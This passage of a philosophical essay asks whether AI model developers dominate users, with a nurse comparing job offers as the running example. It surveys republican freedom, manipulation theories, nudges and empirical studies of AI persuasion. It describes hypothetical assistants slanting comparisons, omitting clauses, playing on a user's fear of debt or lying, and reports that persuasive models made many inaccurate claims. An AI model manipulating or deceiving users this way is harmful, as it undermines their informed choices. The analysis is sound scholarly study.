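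On Carter and Kramer's view, an assistant that is certain never to mislead Ana takes no freedom from her. It may add some if it helps her take up options she would otherwise have missed. But they would ask how anyone could be certain, and to satisfy them, a developer would have to provide evidence about its own future conduct and that of its successors.

### Whether domination makes freedom less valuable

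Boccacci thinks that Carter and Kramer measure the amount of freedom correctly, but that domination also lowers its value. He borrows a case in which an enslaved woman with no training for work has a benevolent owner who rarely asks anything of her and gives her plenty of resources to use as she likes. If he freed her, she would be destitute and face constant interference. By Carter and Kramer's measure, which counts the combinations of actions open to her, she has more freedom enslaved than she would have after her release. Boccacci accepts the count but thinks her owner's power still harms her freedom by making it worth less.

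His argument rests on a distinction between the value of doing something and the value of being free to do it. A non-smoker who sees no value in smoking may still be glad that the choice is entirely hers. People can also value freedom without having a particular action in mind, as Berlin observed of nations that fight an oppressor with no settled idea of what they will do afterwards. Following Carter, Boccacci lists several ways freedom can have value. It is instrumentally valuable because it helps people get what they want, including things they do not yet know they will want. It may also be valuable as an end in itself, or as part of something else that is.

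If the assistant never misleads Ana, her freedom to choose between the jobs gets her the job she prefers as reliably as it would if nobody could have interfered. That freedom therefore keeps its instrumental value, apart from any worry about the future. Any remaining loss must concern what the non-smoker cares about, that the decision is up to her alone. Ana's decision was up to her only because the developer left it to her. Someone who cares only about getting the right job will not see this as a loss.

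This makes it easier to defend the use of assistants while admitting that something is wrong. A defender can say that the assistant gives Ana more freedom of a slightly worse kind, and that an external check would improve the quality of that freedom. Pettit would say this description is too weak for slavery. But if Boccacci is right, a company that never misled its users would still owe them an explanation of why it kept the power to do so, even if it had not made them less free as Carter and Kramer measure freedom.

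### Giants and caregivers

Another objection to the first premise is that it counts some cases as domination when they are not. Kramer imagines a giant, born in an ordinary village, who is strong and intelligent enough to subjugate everyone in it. She loathes the idea and moves to distant hills to avoid even meeting the villagers. There is effectively no chance that she will ever interfere with anyone. Kramer is willing to say that she dominates the villagers, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that she makes them less free.

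Pettit could not easily reply that the giant dominates the villagers only slightly because she dislikes interfering. As Simpson reads him, inner restraints that only make interference unlikely do not affect how free other people are. If they did, a slaveholder who hated giving orders would leave the people he owned freer than one who enjoyed it. A consistent republican would have to accept that the villagers are less free, but could add that they have little to fear, because the giant will almost certainly never use her power. Simpson points out that the example cannot show that republican freedom is impossible, since gentle giants do not exist and a state might be strong enough to restrain one, as the people of Lilliput restrained Gulliver.

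Like the giant, an assistant that never misleads anyone has great power and is not disposed to abuse it. But the giant has gone away, so the villagers choose their jobs without her and might get some warning if she came back. The assistant takes part in Ana's decision as she makes it, which makes it more like Tania at the lift. People who think the giant doesn't reduce the villagers' freedom may be relying on her absence as much as on her character, and they would need a separate argument about an assistant that people consult every day.

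Marilyn Friedman makes a similar objection based on caregiving. Anyone who cares for a small child or a very frail adult needs to be able to interfere with them, often without asking, so defining domination to include this ability means condemning good care along with bad. Simpson lists Friedman and Eva Kittay among the feminist writers who had already given up the claim that only an external check can prevent domination. He agrees with them that a person's good character can be enough to prevent it.

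A republican can answer that the caregiver's power is domination, but worth accepting for the sake of the care. Luck says something similar about a friendly superintelligence. A republican who gives this answer can no longer hold that all domination is wrong, but still has a reason to limit the caregiver's power. This fits how people treat care, since families want inspectors to visit a nursing home even when they like the staff.

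Ana can read her own contracts, so she does not depend on an assistant as a patient depends on a nurse. A blind man who lives alone and has an assistant read him his post gains far more from the help than she does, and he is far less able to notice a slanted summary. If Friedman is right, an assistant that serves him faithfully does not dominate him, provided its good conduct is comparable to a caregiver's good character. Republicans would say that he has the best claim to an external check on the assistant.

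### The coalition problem

For any person and any action, some group of other people could prevent the action if they worked together. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem in 2011. If that possibility amounts to domination, everyone is always dominated, not only the people in the village with Kramer's giant, and there is little point in complaining about domination.

In the same year, Pettit and Christian List tried to solve the problem by saying that a group dominates only if it is organised as an agent, with shared beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professor whose students could stop him from teaching if they all decided to. They may all despise him, but they are a collection of individuals with no plan to drive him out, and he is not at the mercy of any one of them.

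Simpson objects that republicans must treat unorganised groups as having power. He starts with three slaveholders, any two of whom could together control an enslaved man, though none could do so alone. If one is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, either of the kind ones could bring about interference by changing her mind, so the enslaved man plainly lives at their discretion. If all three are kind, at least two would have to change their minds before they could interfere, but he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. Pettit treats this kind of need to ingratiate oneself as a mark of unfreedom.

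A republican might answer that a person is dominated only if a single agent could interfere by deciding to, while everyone else's wishes stayed the same. Kolodny once proposed this test on the republicans' behalf. None of the three kind slaveholders could interfere in this way, so by this standard none of them dominates the man. But Simpson thinks the test overlooks powers that people have only together. Holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble can save him by linking arms to form a chain, even if none of them could save him alone and they have not yet made a plan.

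Pettit himself relies on powers of this kind. He says that the state does not dominate its citizens because they can resist it, in the last resort by revolution. But nobody can carry out a revolution alone, and the citizens are not organised as an agent either. Simpson concludes that, on Pettit's view, the citizen is dominated whether or not unorganised people can have power together. If they can, the same crowd that protects him from the state also has the power to attack him. If they cannot, nobody controls the state, so the state dominates him.

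Frank Lovett responds by distinguishing groups that could form from what he calls latent teams, whose members have solved, or are about to solve, the problems of acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the professor with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. A diner who tells him to leave can count on the staff and the other diners for support, and everyone in the room knows it. A student who charges the lectern has no reason to expect anyone to follow. In a similar example from Pettit's 2026 paper, someone enters a café full of hostile racists, who dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would back him up.

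Lovett's distinction can also answer Simpson's dilemma. Citizens may share an understanding that they will resist a government that cancels an election, but have no such understanding about attacking a neighbour. They would then be a latent team against the state but not against each other. Members of a hated minority might still face a latent team, and republicans want to count such people as less free than others.

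Simpson could reply that citizens leave each other alone only because they have decent attitudes, so the solution still depends on goodwill. That is partly true, but an individual who stops being decent still cannot do much if nobody will join him. The others therefore act as an external check on him, whereas a slaveholder who stops being kind can mistreat his slaves without anyone's help.

Kolodny objects that being unaware of one's potential allies is hardly an external constraint, and that people are likely to find out who would support them. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant. He grants the second, but thinks it shows only that a group may well come to dominate someone, not that it already does.

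Another answer to the coalition problem is to change which possible interference counts. In 2016, List and Laura Valentini proposed a conception called freedom as independence, which keeps the republican idea that merely possible interference reduces freedom but drops the idea that interference under proper control does not. A defender of their view could count only the interference that law and custom permit. A slaveholder would then reduce freedom because he is permitted to whip the people he owns, while neighbours who could form a mob would not, because the mob would be breaking the law.

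Carter and Ronen Shnayderman (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, reject this kind of defence. They argue that if improbable constraints reduce freedom, unfreedom is everywhere, and that distinguishing social rules from other constraints does not avoid this result. One reason to doubt the defence is that a rule may have very little effect. If a law forbade slanted comparisons but nobody enforced it, an assistant could still mislead Ana as easily as before, even though it was no longer permitted to. A republican would want the rule to have some effect on what the developer could get away with.

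These answers to the coalition problem give a developer little basis for denying that it dominates its users. A company is already organised to act, so its power doesn't depend on a crowd of strangers joining in, and a change it makes to an assistant can reach many users. If no law forbids the assistant from slanting a comparison, the restriction to permitted interference would not exempt the developer either. A republican can therefore deny that Ana's neighbours dominate her and still say that the developer does, even if it never uses its power.

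### Being set beneath another person

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans are right to object to the slaveholder but wrong about the reason. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he argues that the enslaved woman's real complaint is that she ranks beneath another person, which he calls subordination. Someone can be subordinate because another person has power over her, because she has less power than others over third parties, or because others give her less respect for no good reason.

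On Kolodny's view, as Pettit describes it, a difference in power does not by itself make the weaker person subordinate. The stronger person must also use the power or endorse it, by welcoming or exploiting it, or the weaker person must submit to it, for instance by fearing it or being grateful that it has not been used. The inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. Kolodny can therefore explain why slavery is so much worse than the case of the giant in the hills, whom the villagers need not fear or thank.

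Kolodny complains that republicans worry about what would happen in an imaginary world, while the enslaved woman has plenty to object to in the actual one. Pettit answers that her owner's power is a fact about the actual world, even though it can be seen only in what he would do if he chose. He notes that Kolodny himself accepts that power over someone includes what one can do to them as well as what one does. Pettit also rejects Kolodny's claim that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer primarily to rank, arguing that a master is someone who has power over others and that his higher rank usually follows from that power.

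Pettit illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of their time give Torvald power over Nora. Pettit argues that if her problem were subordination, Torvald could solve it without any change in the law, by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power. This is somewhat unfair to Kolodny, since Nora might still feel grateful to Torvald for his restraint, and that would count as submission. But Nora would then have to stop feeling grateful to solve the problem, and Pettit finds it odd that the weaker party should have a duty to cultivate indifference or defiance. Republicans would instead change the law so that it protects Nora whether or not she thinks about it.

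The two views differ much more over an assistant than over slavery, where both can be right because an enslaved person has more than one complaint. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be ranked above one another, and that calling a person the inferior of a collective body is a kind of category mistake. On this view, neither a company nor an AI could be Ana's superior, though she might still be subordinate to the people who run the company. Kolodny similarly describes the state as other people once one strips away the robes and badges. But Ana deals with the people who run the company only through a product, she may never have thought about their power, and she can stop using the product whenever she likes. If they never use their power or take pride in it, she has little reason to complain of being ranked below them.

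Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in some other way, though he thinks it less obviously so than being ranked beneath another person. His concession matters in Ana's case because she has most reason to worry about a power she would not notice. If she learned years later that the developer could have sent her to the clinic at will, she could still make the republican complaint that someone else had power over a decision about her own life, even though she had not felt inferior to anyone at the time.

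Kolodny's account is restricted to human beings, so it has the stranger implication that people would not rank beneath Sparrow's superintelligence even if it kept them as pets. Anyone who finds the idea of being kept as a pet disturbing, even if no human being were in charge of the machine, is objecting to its power over people and not to their place in a social hierarchy.

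## When influence on a choice counts as interference

An assistant steers Ana by giving her information, choosing which facts to mention and how to word them, and suggesting what she might do. The argument's second premise is that some steering of this kind is interference. If none of it is, a republican has no reason to object to the developer's power over her choice, however persuasive the assistant is.

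### Misrepresentation and honest argument

Misrepresentation is the most relevant kind of interference on Pettit's list here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling a bicycle's owner that only idiots ride bicycles. If the owner is gullible and easily intimidated, this misrepresents the option of riding it. The bicycle still works perfectly, but the owner now has a false idea of what riding it would be like.

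A lie can affect a decision as much as the removal of an option does. If the assistant falsely told Ana that the clinic had withdrawn its offer, she would be no more likely to take the job than if the clinic really had done so. Carter and Kramer, who count only the removal of an option as interference, could point out that she can still ring the clinic and accept. But she has no reason to ring, because she believes the offer is gone.

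Honest argument does none of the things on Pettit's list. If the assistant points out that the clinic's contract has a repayment clause, both jobs remain as they were and Ana understands one of them better. She may change her mind, and the developer may have wanted her to. The size of the effect doesn't make it interference, since the truth can influence a choice more than lies do.

Interference also has to be deliberate, or nearly so. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes a 1996 paper in which Pettit describes it as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choice. In Hamilton's example, a passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro does not interfere. By the same reasoning, nobody interferes with Ana if the assistant misreads a contract and gives her the wrong notice period. According to Pettit, Philippe Van Parijs thinks that people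 can interfere unknowingly. This disagreement makes little difference to the second premise, which concerns a power to interfere at will, because nobody makes mistakes at will.

Misrepresentation is hardest to distinguish from honest argument when every sentence is true. Any comparison of two long contracts leaves out most of their terms. Ana would not complain if the assistant skipped the clinic's parking rules, but if it skipped the repayment clause, she would naturally assume there wasn't one. Whether an omission misleads her therefore depends on what she can reasonably expect a comparison to include, and people may disagree about that.

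Whether a remark interferes with a choice also depends on the listener. Most cyclists would dismiss the remark about idiots, and it interferes only with someone timid enough to believe it. An assistant with millions of users will have both kinds, so the same sentence could interfere with one user's choice but not another's.

### The gifted persuader

Marilyn Friedman, who raised the objection about caregivers, also objects that republicans would have to treat persuasive people as a threat. Someone with a gift for persuasion could talk gullible people out of their savings. If being able to do this is enough for domination, the persuader dominates every gullible person within reach, even if he only uses his gift to raise money for charity. And if the state's main job is to reduce domination, it seems to have a reason to make persuasive people less persuasive.

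Friedman would avoid this result by counting only actual or attempted interference as domination. Neither the persuader nor Ana's developer would then count as dominating anyone, but this requires giving up the first premise. Victoria Costa objects that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by ingratiating herself with him, or by keeping out of his way, would no longer count as dominated.

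A republican who keeps the first premise can start by separating two things the persuader can do. He could persuade someone to donate her savings by accurately describing a real famine or by inventing one, and only the invention would be interference. This clears honest persuasion of the charge, but it doesn't completely clear the persuader, because a person who can describe a real famine movingly can usually describe an imaginary one just as well.

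Another reply is that fraud is a crime, and on one view people have a power, in the relevant sense, only if they can use it without risking punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this reply for caregivers, and it seems to work at least as well for persuaders. It also removes the worry about the state, which can punish fraud without silencing anyone. But it works only where people can detect the fraud. A swindler's victim eventually notices that her savings are gone, whereas Ana might work at the clinic for years without suspecting that the comparison was slanted.

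Christopher McCammon sets a higher standard for domination because he thinks the idea loses its seriousness if it applies to too many people. He reserves the word for power great enough to justify confidence that one person's will can replace another's. Slaveholders and tyrants have this power because they can make refusal worse than obedience. An assistant cannot punish people for ignoring its advice, so by McCammon's standard Ana's developer would dominate her only if it could count on her believing its lies.

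A republican could also accept that the persuader dominates gullible people to a small degree. This sounds absurd partly because the persuader is one stranger among many. His listeners can see that he wants something from them, and a friend or a bank clerk may warn them. Ana, by contrast, goes to her assistant for advice and gives it both letters because she expects a fair comparison. If the comparison is unfair, nobody else is likely to tell her.

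### Hidden influence and careless influence

Pettit's list includes manipulating how someone perceives or understands an option, so how much steering counts as interference depends partly on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons to do something. He might instead charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of the act, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes the act seem more appropriate than it is. Exaggeration misrepresents an option, but Irving could charm Tonya or make her feel guilty without telling her anything false.

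Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, people are manipulated when they are unaware of something influencing their decision and could not easily discover it if they tried. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done in the open. It also fits the common complaint that people don't notice online influence.

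In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York City. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends the weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels the trip. Janice may understand exactly what he is doing and why. If manipulation had to be hidden, as the hidden-influence account holds, Mike would not have manipulated her, but Klenk thinks he obviously has.

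Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing so. He may plan carefully and still be careless in this sense. For example, Mike could have talked to Janice about crime in the neighbourhood where she meant to stay, but he used guilt instead because it would work.

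Klenk's verdict depends on what Mike was thinking. The fear Janice's parents feel is arguably a reason for her to stay at home, if not a very good one. A father who mentioned it once, because he thought she ought to take it into account, would not be careless in Klenk's sense. Mike is a manipulator on this account only if he would have said the same thing whether or not it gave her a reason.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that no manipulation took place. Susser and his colleagues can answer that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. Klenk thinks an act should count as manipulative because of what the manipulator does, and he worries that the hidden-influence account would encourage governments to educate the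 public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

Neither account matches Pettit's idea of interference. By Klenk's definition, parents manipulate small children whenever they get them to bed without caring whether the method shows the children why they should sleep, and he suspects that this is often permissible. If a developer tuned an assistant solely to make users accept its suggestions, the assistant would manipulate them on Klenk's account even if everything it told them was true, because the tuning would favour whatever worked. Pettit's list would not obviously cover this case. Hidden influence can be harmless too. If an assistant uses shorter sentences late at night because tired people find them easier to follow, a user may take in more of its advice without noticing why, but nobody has misrepresented anything to her.

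### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or what they cost. Governments have used nudges widely since Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in 2008. The best-known nudge is a change of default. According to LSE's *The power to nudge* (2018), the upper house of the Dutch parliament voted in February 2018, by 38 votes to 36, to register people as organ donors unless they opted out. Dutch citizens could donate or refuse under either system, but people tend to stick with the default.

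Nudges are hard to place on Pettit's list because they can work without anything false or hidden. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, gives the example of a doctor who can tell patients either that 90 out of 100 people are alive five years after an operation or that 10 out of 100 are dead. The figures are equivalent, but patients are more likely to agree if they hear the first. If one wording misrepresents the operation, it is hard to see why the other does not. The doctor could give both figures, but she would still have to decide which to give first.

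Defenders of nudging argue that nudges are inevitable, so governments might as well choose good ones. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply that deliberately shaping someone's choice imposes one person's will on another, whereas accidental influences do not. They find something insidious in this even when it is for the person's own good. They argue that a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has at least decided to wear it, whereas someone who brushed his teeth because of a subliminal message would have lost some control over his own thinking. Till Grüne-Yanoff makes the point in republican terms, arguing that merely authorising a government to nudge reduces its citizens' liberty.

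Schmidt agrees that deliberate nudges raise a question about power, but denies that the power to nudge always dominates people. He argues that it dominates them only if they do not control it, and that they can control a government's nudges if these are transparent enough and under democratic control. They don't have to exercise that control all the time. A rider who doesn't mind where she is going can let her horse wander and still be in control, because she could pull on the reins whenever she liked. Dutch citizens who know about the donor rule and can vote out the politicians who made it have similar control, even if they never think about it.

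Schmidt defines the power that worries him in terms of influence over someone's life, whereas Pettit writes of a power to interfere. Schmidt can therefore discuss nudges without deciding whether they are interference. But honest arguments also influence people's lives. If any uncontrolled influence were enough for domination, Friedman's gifted persuader would dominate people even when he told them the truth. A republican who wants to avoid that result still needs Pettit's narrower list of what counts as interference, or something like it.

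Schmidt is more worried about companies, which can nudge their customers without telling them or answering to voters. He argues that public nudges can help contain this power, so people who fear domination should usually want governments to nudge more. For instance, a government could make a savings plan the default for workers whom advertisers are urging to spend. This would offset a company's influence without giving customers any control over the company.

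Ana's assistant cannot avoid nudging her a little, because one of the two offers has to come first. If it lists them alphabetically, nobody has imposed anything on her. If the developer puts the clinic first because it has found that users favour whatever they see first, the developer is using an uncontrolled power to nudge. Ana can ask for a different order, but she has no reason to ask if she does not know that the order was meant to influence her.

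### From individuals to populations

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, doubt that manipulation of individuals explains what is wrong with most algorithmic influence. They discuss advertising, search results, news feeds and recommendations that companies target using people's data. They count it as manipulation when someone undermines a person's ability to choose in line with her own goals, for example by preying on her emotions or biases, in order to change what she does. Like Klenk, they think manipulation can be done openly. They also object to persuasion that relies on concealing a fact that would make it less effective if people knew it. For example, a company might show two people different messages about the same product, each chosen to suit the recipient's personality, and either might resist if they knew this.

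Benn and Lazar therefore accept that some targeted advertising is manipulative, but doubt that it is a very serious wrong to each person who sees it. They think manipulation is worse the more likely it is to succeed, and the worse the resulting choice is for the victim. Studies of online advertising suggested that any one person was unlikely to be swayed, particularly when a lot was at stake. Benn and Lazar make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed because of what platforms showed them.

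Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation with little chance of success shows less disrespect, even to the person it happens to work on. This needs an argument, since a victim might not care how likely the trick was to work. They imagine someone who tries a trick with a small chance of success on, say, 25 people and succeeds with one. Suppose that victim had as serious a complaint as somebody whom a manipulator was sure to sway. The other 24 would then have a complaint nearly as serious, because a failed attempt is not much less wrong than a successful one when success is largely luck. Benn and Lazar find it implausible that the 24 have so serious a complaint.

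The same small chance of changing one person's choice can have large effects across a population, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. Suppose that 50,000 nurses a year ask an assistant to compare a public hospital with a private clinic, and that slanted comparisons would change two decisions in every 100. Ana would probably choose the same job as before, but the hospitals would lose 1,000 nurses to the clinics. In an election, a shift of this size could decide the result. Benn and Lazar are mainly concerned that a few people can exercise so much power over whole groups.

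Benn and Lazar add that this power can do damage even when it doesn't work. In the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, some apparent humans are robots that a central controller can reprogram. If citizens suspected that some of their neighbours were like this, Benn and Lazar argue, they would find it hard to debate with them in good faith. People who think that algorithms control other voters are in a similar position, and only the companies know how far the suspicion is justified. Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is legitimacy, because the only justification for the power companies have acquired over society is the consent of individual users, and that consent is not worth much.

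This challenges the second premise less than it might seem to. Benn and Lazar don't deny that a company would interfere with someone's choice if it deceived her. They doubt that companies can reliably change what a particular person does, which bears on the third premise. They also think that having power can matter even if it isn't used. When they discuss surveillance, they argue that a person lacks sovereignty over her own life if somebody else is able to observe nearly all of it, whether or not anyone looks. They explain in a note that "able" means roughly that an attempt would be likely enough to succeed. By that standard, an advertiser whose attempts to influence people nearly always fail has no objectionable power over a particular person's choice. Whether the same is true of an assistant that someone consults about a job depends on how well it can persuade, which researchers have measured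 separately.

Hamilton thinks that algorithms dominate individuals as well as societies. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise for his partner. The algorithm has changed his behaviour without doing anything to him. But the advertisements would not have misrepresented any of his options, and his complaint seems to be about privacy. Hamilton also argues, more broadly, that users cannot hold algorithms or their developers to account for their influence. That supports the claim that the power is uncontrolled, but it doesn't show that it is a power to interfere.

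Helder's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism*, comes closer to Ana's case. Helder agrees with Benn and Lazar that direct attempts at manipulation cannot be shown to dominate individuals. Helder defines domination as the ability to *make* someone do something other than what she wants, and advertisements that seldom work hardly meet that standard. But Helder argues that companies also manipulate people indirectly by controlling the information they see, and concludes that this, together with the loss of privacy and the lack of alternatives, seriously threatens individual freedom.

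Helder's distinction is useful because an assistant can both urge Ana to take the clinic job and decide what she learns about it. She can disagree with its advice, but she cannot weigh a clause she has never heard of. Ana supplied the contracts herself, so she could still check them. Someone who asked an assistant to find suitable jobs would have no list of the ones it left out.

### Six ways to recommend a job

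Suppose the developer wants more nurses at the clinic, and the assistant openly recommends the job there to Ana. It could support the recommendation in any of these ways.

| What the assistant does | Interference, on Pettit's account | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as careless influence, on Klenk's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States a true reason:** the higher pay would clear her student loan sooner | No | No, because she knows what is influencing her | Only if the developer would have used anything that worked |
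| **Omits a fact:** the clause about repaying her training costs | Yes, if she reasonably expects the comparison to include it | Yes, unless she could easily find out | Yes |
| **Reorders the offers:** the clinic comes first because users favour what they see first | Probably not | Yes, unless she could easily notice the effect | Yes |
| **Flatters her:** a nurse as good as she is belongs at the clinic | Only if it gives her a false idea of the job | Not if she recognises it as flattery | Yes |
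| **Exploits a known fear:** it keeps mentioning money because she once told it that she was afraid of debt | Only if it distorts how she sees the hospital job | Not if she can see what it is doing | Yes, unless the aim is to show her a real risk |
| **Lies:** the hospital is about to close her ward | Yes | Yes, unless she could easily find out | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about order, flattery and fear. Benn and Lazar would probably side with Klenk on fear, since they think that preying on someone's emotions can be manipulative even if she knows it is happening. On Pettit's account, these cases depend on whether Ana ends up with a distorted idea of one of the jobs, which may be impossible to tell.

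A lie that Ana believes is enough to make the second premise true, so a reader could regard flattery, listing options in a favourable order and even playing on her fear of debt as ordinary salesmanship and still accept the premise. To reject it, a reader would have to hold, with Carter and Kramer, that deceiving a person about her options never interferes with her choice.

Domination also doesn't require the assistant to actually lie. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists deception and domination as separate ways AI systems can fail the people they are meant to help. A republican has a reason to separate them, because an assistant that gave Ana only true reasons would not deceive her, but its developer might still dominate her if it could have made the assistant lie to her at will.

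## How far AI systems can steer people

A developer that made its assistant lie to Ana might not change her mind. She might already know the clinic, distrust the assistant, or want to stay in her town whatever the contracts said. Whether the assistant or its developer has the capacity to steer her choice by interfering with it, as the third premise claims, is therefore partly a question of fact. Researchers have begun to answer it by asking language models, which AI assistants run on, to change people's minds and measuring how far they succeed.

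### What "could steer" means

Pettit's definition requires an agent to be able to interfere at will, or more or less at will, so the physical possibility of steering someone is not enough. An assistant that can write any sentence can write the one that would send Ana to the clinic, but a stranger on the bus might happen to say the same sentence. Similarly, a burglar who doesn't know the combination of a safe could dial the right numbers by luck, but nobody would say that he has the power to open it. The assistant also needs the skill to find words that would work on Ana and an opportunity to use them, which she provides when she gives it both letters.

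People also say that someone "could" do a thing to mean that he could get away with it. A bank clerk with the keys to the vault has the skill and the opportunity to empty it, but he would probably go to prison. On the republican view, domination requires that an agent has the skill and the opportunity to interfere and that no external check restrains it. The threat of prison helps to check the clerk's power, so it bears on the fourth premise more than on the third. Penalties do little to deter steering that nobody notices, so an experiment on persuasion is more useful if it records how many people realised what was happening as well as how many changed their minds.

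When we ask what a person could do "if they wanted to", we imagine different wishes and the same abilities. This is harder with an assistant, because training gives it both its abilities and whatever it has in place of wishes, so retraining it might change both at once. But a developer can also redirect an assistant with a few lines of written instructions, without changing its abilities. If a fair-minded assistant steers people effectively as soon as someone instructs it to, it already had the skill. If it would first need months of further training, then in Pettit's terms there is so far only a risk that it will become able to steer them, although a developer that could easily do the training might already have the power.

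### Changing opinions

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of the largest projects on AI persuasion. For the earliest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Among participants who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

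The models needed little more than an instruction to persuade people. Opinions shifted by 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when the instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade a participant best, and sent the participant that reply. This added 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, which apparently could already do most of what was measured when prompted.

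A developer's own training can still make a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. So an update to an assistant might make it considerably more persuasive, and users would have no obvious way to tell.

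The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and many of them were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Such a system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version.

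The false claims, however, do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This matters for the third premise because honest argument is not interference. If accurate facts produced most of a 9.4-point shift, most of that shift is not evidence of a power to interfere. But some of the accurate arguments may still have been dishonest, since a model can select which facts to mention. David Rand, a senior author of the project, told Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

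Rand, Hause Lin and others also ran experiments on real elections, published in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned more than 2,300 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

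The same method had much larger effects elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved the attitudes and voting intentions of opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. A plausible explanation is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had firm views on psychedelics. If so, how far an assistant can steer people depends heavily on how settled their opinions are, and people often consult assistants because they are undecided.

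### AI and expert persuaders

Friedman imagined a gifted persuader who could talk gullible people out of their savings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for real gifted persuaders and compared them with AI. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they randomly matched each participant with either a human persuader or an AI, without telling participants which. Three of the experiments concerned British policy issues and measured opinions on the same 0 to 100 scale. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

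| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
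| AI | None | About 13 points |

The experts had good reason to try because the best won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments appeared more persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

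The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost no connection with the proportion of false claims in the conversation, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as much as true ones were.

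This last result is more worrying for Ana than the AI's victory, because if people can't tell true claims from false ones, their own judgement gives them little protection when a persuader starts to lie. An AI that shifts opinions five points further than a world-class debater has the same kind of power as the debater, and most people would not say that debaters dominate their audiences.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants in the three opinion experiments again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A political campaign would need to keep talking to voters to hold on to such gains. But an influence that wears off within weeks could still decide where Ana works, because she only has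 to sign a contract once.

### Changing what people do

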